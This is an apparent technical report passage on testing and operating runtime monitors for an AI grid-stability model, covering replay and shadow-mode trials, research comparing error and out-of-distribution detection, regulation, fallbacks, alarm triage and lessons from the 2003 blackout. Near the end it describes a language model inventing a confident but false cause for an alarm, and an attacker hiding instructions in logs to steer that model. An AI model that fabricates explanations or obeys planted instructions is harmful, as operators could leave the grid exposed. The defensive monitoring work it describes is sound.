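If the budget is one false alarm a week, the monitor should raise no more than 39 false alarms on a year of old recordings. That result would give the operator 95% confidence that the true rate is below one a week, assuming that the alarms are independent. A monitor that raised 52 could easily have a true rate above the budget. Alarms often come in clusters, so the operator should also look at the worst week. An engineer has to examine every alarm, because the recordings may contain real faults.

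Replay does not show how the monitor reacts to conditions missing from its baseline. To test this, engineers rebuild the baseline without a whole regime, such as every summer evening with two lines out of service, and then replay that regime. Leaving out random seconds would not work, because almost identical neighbouring seconds would stay in the baseline. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, had the same problem with images of airport runways. They kept all images of each runway together and used 22 runways for training and five others for validation.

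If the model's training data included the regime, this tests only the monitor. To simulate a condition that is also new to the model, engineers have to retrain a copy of it without data from the regime and build a baseline for that copy.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the monitor runs on live data and records its alarms, but the control room does not see them and no equipment responds. An engineer should still review the alarms every day. If one reveals a wrong answer from the AI model, the engineer should report it to the control room like any other software fault.

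Thirteen weeks is a reasonable minimum for a shadow-mode trial, preferably including the season with the worst weather. If the true rate were one false alarm a week, the chance of seeing 20 or more in 13 weeks would be less than 5%. Shadow mode also exposes problems that a replay can miss, such as lost records, full disks and answers that arrive late when the computer is busy. If engineers change a limit during the trial, they should restart the 13 weeks.

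A trial with no alarms does not show that the monitor can detect faults, because there may have been none to detect. The operator can add a few artificial faults, for example by sending a drifting reading to the monitor's copy of the model once a week. The live model must not receive these readings.

### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers

A monitor may flag a heatwave that is missing from its baseline even though the model's answers are all correct. Engineers may disagree about whether this flag is a detection or a false alarm, because that depends on what the monitor is supposed to find.

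Much of the research on monitors treats the task as finding out-of-distribution inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should instead find wrong predictions. They give two reasons:

- An unfamiliar input is hard to define. When they brightened a set of photographs step by step, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. It is not obvious at which step the photographs become unfamiliar.
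- Models get some familiar inputs wrong and some unfamiliar ones right.

They tested the argument in 54 cases, using two networks and three ordinary image datasets, each paired with nine unfamiliar datasets. The unfamiliar datasets contained new kinds of object, degraded images or manipulated images.

Guérin and colleagues first simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they could do because they knew where each image came from. For new kinds of object, the easiest case, this detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most tests. It missed more with degraded and manipulated images, and it rejected many correct predictions. They then compared six real monitors in pairs and found that the rankings differed depending on whether the monitors were judged on catching errors or on catching unfamiliar inputs. For example, Outside-the-Box, which uses activation ranges, caught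 the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way at catching unfamiliar inputs.

The 7% figure depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains, and the share could be much higher in actual use. Suppose that 1% of a model's inputs are unfamiliar, and that it gets half of those wrong but only 1% of the familiar ones. Familiar inputs then cause about two thirds of all errors, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss all of them.

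Hodge and colleagues suggest that the ability to detect unfamiliar inputs could be one of the criteria for accepting a system. They point out that a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough, assumes a particular set of operating conditions. Outside those conditions nobody can guarantee the model's safety, even if its answers happen to be right. They agree that an unfamiliar input is not necessarily unsafe, and criticise researchers who treat the two as the same.

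Dario and colleagues combined the two views. They tested three monitors on a model that finds the runway in images taken during landing. One checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the approved range, another checked the image's general appearance, such as its brightness, and the third checked the model's activations. They scored each monitor by comparing its warnings with the model's actual errors. The table gives the results as shares of 2,212 synthetic images.

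| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Wrong results accepted | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image appearance | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Activations | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The activation monitor caught nearly as many errors as each of the other monitors and rejected less than half as many correct results. But it did badly on degraded images. With the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of the images, and the activation monitor correctly rejected only 4.7% of all images. The appearance monitor caught all the errors, but only because it rejected every image.

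Dario and colleagues consider high rejection rates acceptable for such images because the images are rare. A grid operator cannot accept high rejection rates during storms, because that is when it most needs the model. Even on ordinary images, the three monitors together rejected almost 40% of the correct results, and Dario and colleagues conclude that this kind of loss is still too great for safety-critical use.

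The case for judging monitors by wrong predictions seems strong, but its support is less independent than it looks because Guérin, Delmas and Jérémie Guiochet all co-wrote the 2022 paper, the landing study and the survey by Sena Ferreira and colleagues.

### Two monitors for the example network

In a hypothetical test, the operator has 10,000 cases with known answers, 8,000 from familiar conditions and 2,000 from unfamiliar ones. The model gets 100 wrong in each group. Monitor A measures how far the readings are from the baseline. Monitor B checks for activations that often accompany errors.

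| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases flagged | 80 of 8,000 (1%) | 80 of 8,000 (1%) |
| Unfamiliar cases flagged | 1,800 of 2,000 (90%) | 300 of 2,000 (15%) |
| Wrong answers flagged | 91 of 200 (45.5%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Correct answers flagged | 1,789 of 9,800 (18.3%) | 240 of 9,800 (2.4%) |

Monitor A detects six times as many unfamiliar inputs as monitor B while flagging the same number of familiar ones. But monitor B is better at detecting wrong answers, because it catches more of them and flags far fewer correct answers.

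For the example network, the operator should decide which monitor to approve based on wrong answers. Guérin and colleagues note that errors are easy to count when the test data has labels. On a grid, the labels come from simulation. Each case takes ten minutes, so seven computers can check all 10,000 in about ten days, which is practical for a one-off test.

The operator should still report separately how well the monitor detects unfamiliar inputs. The simulator may be wrong about a condition that engineers have never seen, and then the count of wrong answers will be wrong too. If the operator has approved the model only for certain conditions, a simple rule based on the outage schedule and the weather can also show when the grid is outside those conditions.

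### Little public evidence from grids

An operator cannot rely on published rankings to choose a monitor. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a public tool that tunes and compares 19 monitors. In one test on a network that reads handwritten digits, the GradNorm monitor detected noisy images better than the others compared, with an AUROC of 0.89. On images with inverted colours, its AUROC was 0, meaning it ranked every inverted image as more normal than the ordinary ones.

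The nine datasets supplied with the tool all contain images. Hodge and colleagues write that benchmarks exist for images but that other fields still need standard datasets and methods. Users can add their own model and data, so an operator could use the tool for a stability model after some programming.

It is unclear whether anyone has published a benchmark or a field trial of activation monitoring on a grid model. AEGIS may supply one if its planned laboratory trials go ahead. Until such results are available, the operator's own tests are the main evidence for or against a monitor.

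### Binding rules

In the United States, companies that own or operate the high-voltage grid must follow NERC's reliability standards, which FERC, a federal regulator, enforces. A law firm's article on Mondaq (2026) lists three cybersecurity standards for AI systems that interact with operational equipment: CIP-005 on the protected network's boundary, CIP-007 on system security and CIP-010 on configuration changes.

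These standards affect the monitor as well as the model. A link that carries activations out of the protected network has to pass through an approved point on the network's boundary, and a new version of the monitor's software may count as a configuration change. For the systems with the greatest potential impact, version 4 of CIP-010 generally requires a test before such a change. But that test checks whether the security controls still work, so a monitor could pass it even if it couldn't detect any faults.

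Another NERC standard, TOP-010, requires transmission operators to have a procedure for judging the quality of the analysis behind their real-time assessments of the grid. If the stability model contributes to these assessments, operators could use the monitor's results in that procedure. They should check the current version of each standard.

Mondaq warns that frequent updates to a model can make the rules on access and changes hard to meet, which is another reason to update the baseline rarely. It also says it is unsettled whether an operator would face the same penalties for an AI system's decision as for a person's. When NERC sets a penalty, it considers whether the company had a compliance programme, so good test records may help.

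State rules are less developed. As of August 2026, no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, according to Mondaq. Arizona had opened an examination and planned a workshop for October. New York has ordered an inventory of AI uses, but the order does not cover how utilities should test a monitor.

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and assess whether their systems meet the Act's requirements. Companies that use these systems must monitor how they operate and keep the logs for at least six months.

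These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to electricity supply. It is unclear whether a model that only advises operators counts as a safety component. The Act's introductory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, which might exempt a monitor that only looks for tampering. An operator should get legal advice on both points before it buys a system that will still be in use in 2028.

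### Voluntary guidance

NERC also publishes non-binding advice. The American Public Power Association describes a NERC white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, which notes the rapid growth of new products and the increasing complexity of the grid. In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies and several partner governments published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. It recommends human oversight and plans for responding to AI failures.

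SAFERai.power, a project to help utilities decide whether an AI system is ready for use, is the closest thing to an approval template for utilities, but it is still in development. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) announced the project on 6 August 2026. It has more than 25 founding members, including NERC, the grid operators MISO and PJM, and technology companies such as Microsoft and NVIDIA.

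The central part of EPRI's *SAFERai* project is the AI System Risk File, a minimum set of evidence for each important use of AI. According to the project's page, the file covers the system's purpose, the origin of its data, its capabilities and limits, human oversight, test results, conditions of use, monitoring, incidents, and the events that require a new assessment. EPRI also plans protocols for testing and for monitoring drift and anomalies. Pilot evaluations are due in months 7 to 12, version 1.0 in months 13 to 18, and the full set of tools in 2028.

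An operator can already organise its records under these headings. EPRI separates the provider's evidence about a product from the utility's evidence about its own installation, because a sound product can still be unsafe in a particular setting. For a monitor, a vendor could supply the fault-injection results for the model it sells. The replay, held-out-regime and shadow-mode tests depend on the operator's own grid, so the operator has to run them itself and repeat them when the model or the grid changes significantly.

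## Acting on an alarm

Once the monitor is in service, the control room needs a plan for responding to its alarms. The right response depends mainly on how much time there is. If a model's output drives equipment within seconds, software has to switch to the fallback, which is the method used when the model's output can't be trusted. If the model advises people who have several minutes to act, an operator can check the alarm before deciding what to do.

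### Seconds or minutes

The blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, developed on both timescales. Three major lines in Ohio failed between 15:05 and 15:41 after touching overgrown trees. *How and Why the Blackout Began*, a chapter of the official interim report, says that at about 15:46 the only way to prevent the blackout was to disconnect at least 1,500 to 2,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and that even this may have been too late. People therefore had at least 40 minutes to act before the final cascade, which was too fast for them to stop. IEEE Spectrum's *Darkness Falls* reports that the Pennsylvania system disconnected within six seconds of a failure at 16:10:38, that New England followed within a minute, and that the cascade was essentially complete by 16:13.

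A model that chooses which generators to disconnect after a short circuit needs an automatic fallback, because an operator takes at least a few minutes to deal with an alarm. Even the four-of-six rule takes at least four seconds at one inference per second, so the software has to act on a single flag. It withholds the flagged output and applies a fixed rule that engineers have worked out in advance.

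If the software switched to the fallback after every single flag, TERMon's false-positive rate would cause about 890 switches a day, or one every 97 seconds. The grid would have to tolerate the fixed rule that often, or engineers would have to set much wider limits. In a storm, the monitor might flag 30% of normal inferences, and the software could switch to the fallback and back about 13 times a minute. This may do more harm than using either the model or the fallback alone. To prevent it, the software can keep the fallback in place until a person approves the return to the model.

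An attacker who can trigger flags can choose when the fallback starts, so engineers should test what happens when it starts at the worst possible time. Switching to the fallback must never disable the grid's conventional protective equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, from the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, lists bypassed safety processes among the risks of AI in industrial control.

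When a model only advises, the operator can consider information the monitor lacks, such as a phone call from a repair crew. But the operator may be busy or may simply trust what the screen shows. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked operators to think aloud in the control room of TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. A day ahead, operators could compare several scenarios. Close to real time, they faced less uncertainty but more time pressure, and needed one workable plan quickly.

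An alarm about tomorrow's demand forecast can wait for an engineer, but an alarm about the grid's current stability needs a default action in case nobody responds. For example, the software could remove the model's answer from the screen if nobody responds within two minutes.

### Fallbacks for a stability model

The example operator could use any of four fallbacks. The times and costs in the table are invented, except those that follow from the earlier examples.

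| Fallback | Time to the first answer | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | Ten minutes | Each answer describes the grid of ten minutes ago | The readings or the map of the grid are wrong |
| Previous model version | Under a second, if already loaded | Lower accuracy if the grid has changed | The fault is older than the update, or lies in the readings |
| Independent simpler model | Under a second | More wrong answers | It shares the main model's sensors or training errors |
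| Conservative operating limits | None needed, but up to 30 minutes to comply | 300 megawatts of capacity | Conditions are worse than the studies assumed |

Full simulation is the most reliable of the four. The operator can shorten the wait by dividing the list of disturbances among several computers, or by starting with those closest to the problem. For planning software, Koster and colleagues similarly propose that the operator restrict the calculation to one region so that it finishes within five minutes.

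Restoring a previous version of the model helps only if the latest update introduced the fault. The older version may also be out of date, and in the simulated tests described earlier, outdated models lost much of their accuracy after a sudden change in the grid. If the problem is a flipped bit in memory, reloading the signed copy of the current version is a better remedy.

The simpler model, perhaps a decision tree, should run all the time so that its answer is ready. A different team should train it, preferably on simulations from different software and with some different sensors. Otherwise the two models may make the same mistakes, and their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right.

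Conservative limits don't require a prediction. Engineers work out in advance how much power a group of lines can carry even if a disturbance on the planning list strikes in the season's worst conditions. Suppose that operators can send 2,000 megawatts into a city when they trust the model, but only 1,700 under the conservative limit. If power stations in the city can replace the missing 300 megawatts at an extra $40 per megawatt-hour, the limit costs $12,000 an hour. One hour-long false alarm a week would cost $624,000 a year.

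If those stations can raise their output by 10 megawatts a minute, complying with the lower limit takes 30 minutes. The rules in force in 2003 allowed at most 30 minutes to return to safe limits after an unexpected event. If the stations have no spare capacity, the operator can comply only by cutting off customers.

### Switching off a correct model

The main danger of a false alarm during a disturbance is that the operator disconnects customers unnecessarily. A storm may already have reduced the available generation, and the operator could disconnect 300 megawatts of customers even though the grid was stable.

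Switching to a less accurate fallback can also increase the number of wrong answers. Suppose that the main model gets 1% of cases wrong and the simpler model 5%. The monitor flags 60% of the main model's wrong answers. As in the earlier storm example, it also flags 0.4% of correct answers in calm weather and 30% in storms. The share of flagged answers that are wrong is then

0.6 × 0.01 / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.004 × 0.99) ≈ 60% in calm weather

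0.6 × 0.01 / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 2% in a storm.

If the simpler model is also wrong in 5% of flagged cases, switching to it in calm weather reduces their error rate from 60% to 5%. In a storm, switching raises the rate from 2% to 5%. Switching in a storm would reduce errors only if the main model got more than about 2.6% of all storm cases wrong. It could well do so, because it is most likely to fail in storms. The operator should therefore measure both models' accuracy on simulated storms before choosing a rule.

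The comparison weights all errors equally, but missing a real instability usually does far more harm than restricting a stable grid. An operator might therefore accept the less accurate model if it rarely misses an unstable case.

### When the monitor itself fails

A silent monitor may mean that the model is healthy or that the monitor has stopped working. FirstEnergy, the utility whose alarm counts appeared in the section on thresholds, lost its alarms in 2003 without noticing. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, describes the failure in detail.

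The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled shortly after 14:14, apparently while processing an alarm. New data accumulated until the memory buffers overflowed. Most of the control system continued to collect valid measurements, but the operators received no more alarms, and nothing in the system could notify them of the failure.

When the main server failed at 14:41, the alarm program, already stalled, moved to the backup computer, which failed 13 minutes later. Each failure sent an automatic page to the IT staff, who did not tell the control room. They had restarted the main server by 15:08, and its diagnostics showed that every expected process was running. But the alarm program was still frozen, and nobody asked the operators whether their alarms had returned.

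FirstEnergy's operators took the lack of alarms as a sign that the grid was fine. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility called about a line that had briefly tripped, but FirstEnergy had no alarm for it, and an operator dismissed the report. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling with a flat line at the last valid measurement, and the investigators found no indication that any operator had noticed.

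An operator told the IT staff about the missing alarms at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid one. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) gives a slightly longer time, more than 90 minutes, before the operators suspected a failure. All three lines had failed by then. Trees brought the lines down, but the operators lost most of the time they had to respond because the alarm software had failed.

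NERC's *TOP-010-1* now requires transmission operators to have an alarm process monitor, which notifies them if the software that produces their real-time alarms fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives a heartbeat or watchdog as examples and says the monitor must not fail at the same time as the software it watches. The requirement may not cover a separate monitor for an AI model, but the same precaution makes sense for that monitor too.

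In the example system, the monitor could send a numbered message every second to a watchdog program on another computer. If no new number arrived for five seconds, the control room would see a warning that the AI monitor had stopped. The screen should also show the time of the last completed check, so that operators can tell a frozen display from one that has no alarms to show.

A heartbeat shows only that one program is running, as did FirstEnergy's diagnostics at 15:08, so the operator also needs to test the whole chain. Once an hour, the watchdog could send the monitor an artificial record with an activation far outside its limits, then check that a test alarm appears on the control-room screen within ten seconds. If the test fails, the model may still be correct, but the operator should treat it as unmonitored and run more simulations until an engineer has repaired the monitor.

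### A triage sequence

Software can run most of the following checks within seconds. It should start the simulation as soon as the alarm arrives, because that takes the longest.

1. Check the monitor. Confirm that its heartbeat is current, no records are missing, the last test alarm worked and the baseline belongs to the model version in use.
2. Check the sensors. NERC's rationale lists common signs of bad data, including values outside a set range, values that have not updated in time and values that someone entered by hand. Then check whether the measurement residuals are normal.
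3. Compare the hash of the weights in memory with the signed one.
4. Rerun the saved input on a clean copy of the model on another computer. If the weight hashes match but the activations differ by more than rounding error, suspect the code, the link that carries the readings or the program that reports the activations.
5. Compare the model's answer with the simulation.
6. Isolate the model if its answer is wrong or a check points to tampering. Stop its output from reaching the screen or any equipment, and disconnect its computer from the network, but leave the power on so that the contents of memory survive.
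7. Preserve the evidence. Save the rolling buffer, the readings, the execution paths, the hashes and a record of who did what and when. After suspected tampering, also take a memory image, from which a tool such as AI Psychiatry can recover the model.
8. Restore the service. Load the signed copy, replay a fixed set of readings, send a test alarm and ask the control room to confirm that it arrived.

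If an early check shows that someone has altered the model, the operator should isolate it at once and finish the other checks afterwards.

Two mistakes at MISO, the regional grid coordinator, on the day of the 2003 blackout show what can go wrong in steps 2 and 8. At about 12:15, MISO's state estimator gave results that fitted the measurements badly because its map of the grid showed a line in service that was actually out. High residuals can therefore come from an outdated map as well as a bad sensor.

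An analyst corrected the map, but while looking for the problem he had switched off the trigger that ran the software every five minutes. He forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch. By the time someone discovered this, at about 14:40, the map was wrong about another line. The software returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the loss of the line that started the cascade. Anyone who switches off part of the monitor during triage should therefore list it, and a second person should go through the list before the model returns to service.

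### One alarm, minute by minute

Suppose that the example operator has all these checks in place, and that a thunderstorm arrives on a summer evening.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 17:40 | Lightning trips a line while another is out for maintenance. About 1,950 megawatts are flowing into the city, and the model answers "stable, 97%". Within seconds, the monitor has flagged four of the last six inferences and raises an alarm. The screen marks the model's answer as unverified. A full simulation starts with the disturbances closest to the failed line. |
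| 17:41 | The heartbeat and the last test alarm are normal. All 20 measurement units are reporting, and the residual total J is 34, close to its usual average of 30. The operator asks power stations in the city to raise their output, which reduces the flow by 10 megawatts a minute. |
| 17:42 | The weight hash matches, and a clean copy of the model produces the same activations. This leaves an unfamiliar grid condition, false readings that agree with one another, or a fault that both copies share. |
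| 17:43 | The simpler model also answers "stable". The operator gives this little weight, because neither model's training data included this pair of outages. |
| 17:45 | The simulation finds an unstable case. A short circuit on a neighbouring line would make one generator lose synchronism. The operator adopts the 1,700-megawatt limit and removes the model's answer from the screen. |
| 17:50 | The simulation reaches the end of the list, with two more unstable cases. An engineer saves the records from before and after the alarm. |
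| 18:06 | The flow reaches 1,700 megawatts. A new simulation starts and, ten minutes later, finds every case stable. |

The most useful decision was to start reducing the flow at 17:41, before anyone knew whether the model was wrong. If the alarm had been false, the flow would have been 90 megawatts lower by 17:50, the extra generation would have cost about $540, and the operator could have raised the flow again at the same rate. Waiting for the full simulation would have left the grid exposed for another nine minutes. When an alarm is uncertain, a small, reversible step is better than ignoring it or imposing the full limit at once, which in this case could have meant cutting off customers.

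The model gave a wrong answer because its training data did not cover the conditions, so reloading it would not have helped. The operator has to rely on simulation until one of the lines returns to service or engineers update the model.

### How people respond to alarms and advice

The operator in this example does everything right. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes how 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, behaved in a simulated control room for a chemical plant with 80 possible alarms. After an hour of training, they had another hour to deal with three increasingly difficult equipment failures.

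The participants were in four groups. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports 23 people in each. The first group had paper procedures and alarms in no order of importance. The second had prioritised alarms, the third also had procedures on the screen, and the fourth had both of these and advice from an AI system.

People without prioritised alarms took longer to react, and some followed the wrong procedure because they could not tell which alarm mattered most. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the others, but none of them managed to. An alarm about an AI model will often arrive during a storm, so the control room cannot rely on telling operators to ignore less important alarms. The software has to hold those alarms back or rank them lower.

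Many participants in the fourth group preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI system's advice. Some used the advice only when they had no time to work through a procedure. When the advice and a procedure seemed to conflict, participants stopped using the AI system. These observations were reported without counts, and experienced operators might behave differently.

The evidence from real grid operators is more encouraging, but it covers only cases where the AI's advice was good. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) tested TenneT's GridOptions, which suggests several ways to prevent overloaded lines over the next 24 hours and leaves every decision to people. All eight senior operators who use it took part. Their trust in AI tools averaged 69.2 out of 100, and their success at set tasks averaged 90. Three of them also rated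 the tool's ease of use at 91.7 and the amount of work it involved at zero. Viebahn and colleagues had chosen two of these three because they had done well in the first tests.

None of the tests included a poor suggestion from the tool, so the study does not show whether operators would notice one or how they would react to a warning about it. Viebahn and colleagues also acknowledge that a more stressful situation might have produced different results.

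An operator can test this in its own training simulator. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), describes suitable measurements. They include how long a person takes to solve a grid problem, how much the person changes on the grid and how far the grid remains outside its limits. A questionnaire measures trust, and variation in heart rate serves as a sign of mental workload. The pilot had only one participant, so its results are weak evidence about operators in general.

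PNNL's *Using Bad Data to Train Good Grid Dispatchers* describes how the laboratory has also trained dispatchers on a simulator that shows them faulty readings. A similar drill for AI alarms could give each operator ten alarms, five on wrong answers from the model and five on correct ones. Trainers would count the wrong answers the operator accepted and the correct answers the operator rejected. They would need both counts because an operator who rejected all ten answers would score perfectly on the first.

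*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) recommends introducing AI tools in control rooms in small steps, so that people can learn to use them and come to trust them. Drills could start while the monitor is still in shadow mode.

### Wording the alarm

An alarm that reads "layer 2, neuron 17: 4.1, limit 2.6" is accurate but gives the operator nothing to do. The message should begin with the possible consequence and the recommended action. For the alarm at 17:40, it could read:

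> The grid may be unstable, although the AI model shows "stable". Start reducing the flow into the city towards 1,700 MW. The first simulation results are due by 17:45 and the full results by 17:50. This alarm was raised because the model's internal behaviour is outside its normal range. The cause is not yet known.

In the experiment by Amazu and colleagues, some procedures gave no waiting time after an action, and participants were tempted to react immediately. The message therefore states when the next result will arrive. Participants also wanted to know whether their actions had worked, so a second message could confirm at 18:16 that the grid is stable at the lower flow.

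The recommended action must match the control room's written procedure, given how participants reacted when the two seemed to conflict. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. The button that removes the model's answer should therefore look different from the one that acknowledges the alarm, and be placed far from it.

Neuron-level detail and the results of the triage checks belong on a second page for engineers. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) argues that operators need to understand not only a recommendation but also the assumptions and computational path behind it. That is a good reason to make the second page easy to open, though few operators would have time to read it in the first minute after an alarm.

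### Reports written by a language model

In AEGIS, the language model that summarises anomalies for the operator would also trace each one to a particular activation or path change. Oygenblik acknowledges a "fundamental disconnect" between such anomalies and a report users can understand. His solution is to report the system-wide effect and suggest countermeasures, without details of the component that caused the problem.

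This puts the information in a sensible order, but the language model still has to infer a cause from an unusual activation, which rarely identifies one. A corrupted weight, a drifting sensor and a thunderstorm could all push the same neuron out of range. The language model can still produce a confident explanation. For the alarm at 17:40, it might write that the lightning had disturbed the clock of measurement unit 12, that the stability answer remained reliable, and that a technician should recalibrate the unit in the morning. This sounds reasonable, and the lightning strike was real, but an operator who believed the explanation would have left 1,950 megawatts flowing into the city.

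This mistake cannot happen with the fixed message above, because engineers wrote it in advance and included no claim about the cause. The message also appears immediately and doesn't depend on a second AI system that could go wrong. An attacker might influence the language model through the logs, for example by hiding instructions in the function names of a tampered program.

Checking the language model's output with conventional software would remove some errors. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* describes such checks as an increasingly central design principle for language-model agents in power systems, because the agents' suggestions have to respect voltage limits and equipment capacity. A simulation can confirm that a recommended action is safe but not that a faulty clock caused the alarm, so a wrong diagnosis could still pass.

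*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents early work on agents that run simulations for transmission operators and summarise the results. It treats traceability and human oversight as requirements, and lists reliability and trust among open challenges. These agents support grid studies, where an engineer has more time to check a summary than an operator has during an alarm.

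A language model would be more useful after the urgent phase. Ten minutes of records from the example network contain 58,200 activations and scores, and a draft from the model that points out the unusual ones could save an engineer hours. Each statement in the draft should link to the record that supports it, and the draft should include a cause only if the triage checks have established one.

Oygenblik plans to evaluate the reports through qualitative analysis. Operators would also need to know how often the reports are wrong. To measure this, engineers could generate reports on 100 alarms with known causes, plus some whose causes cannot be determined from the records, for which the correct report is "unknown". They would count the wrong explanations, then show the reports to operators and count how many of the wrong explanations the operators believed. Even if none of the reports on the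 100 alarms with known causes was wrong, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%.
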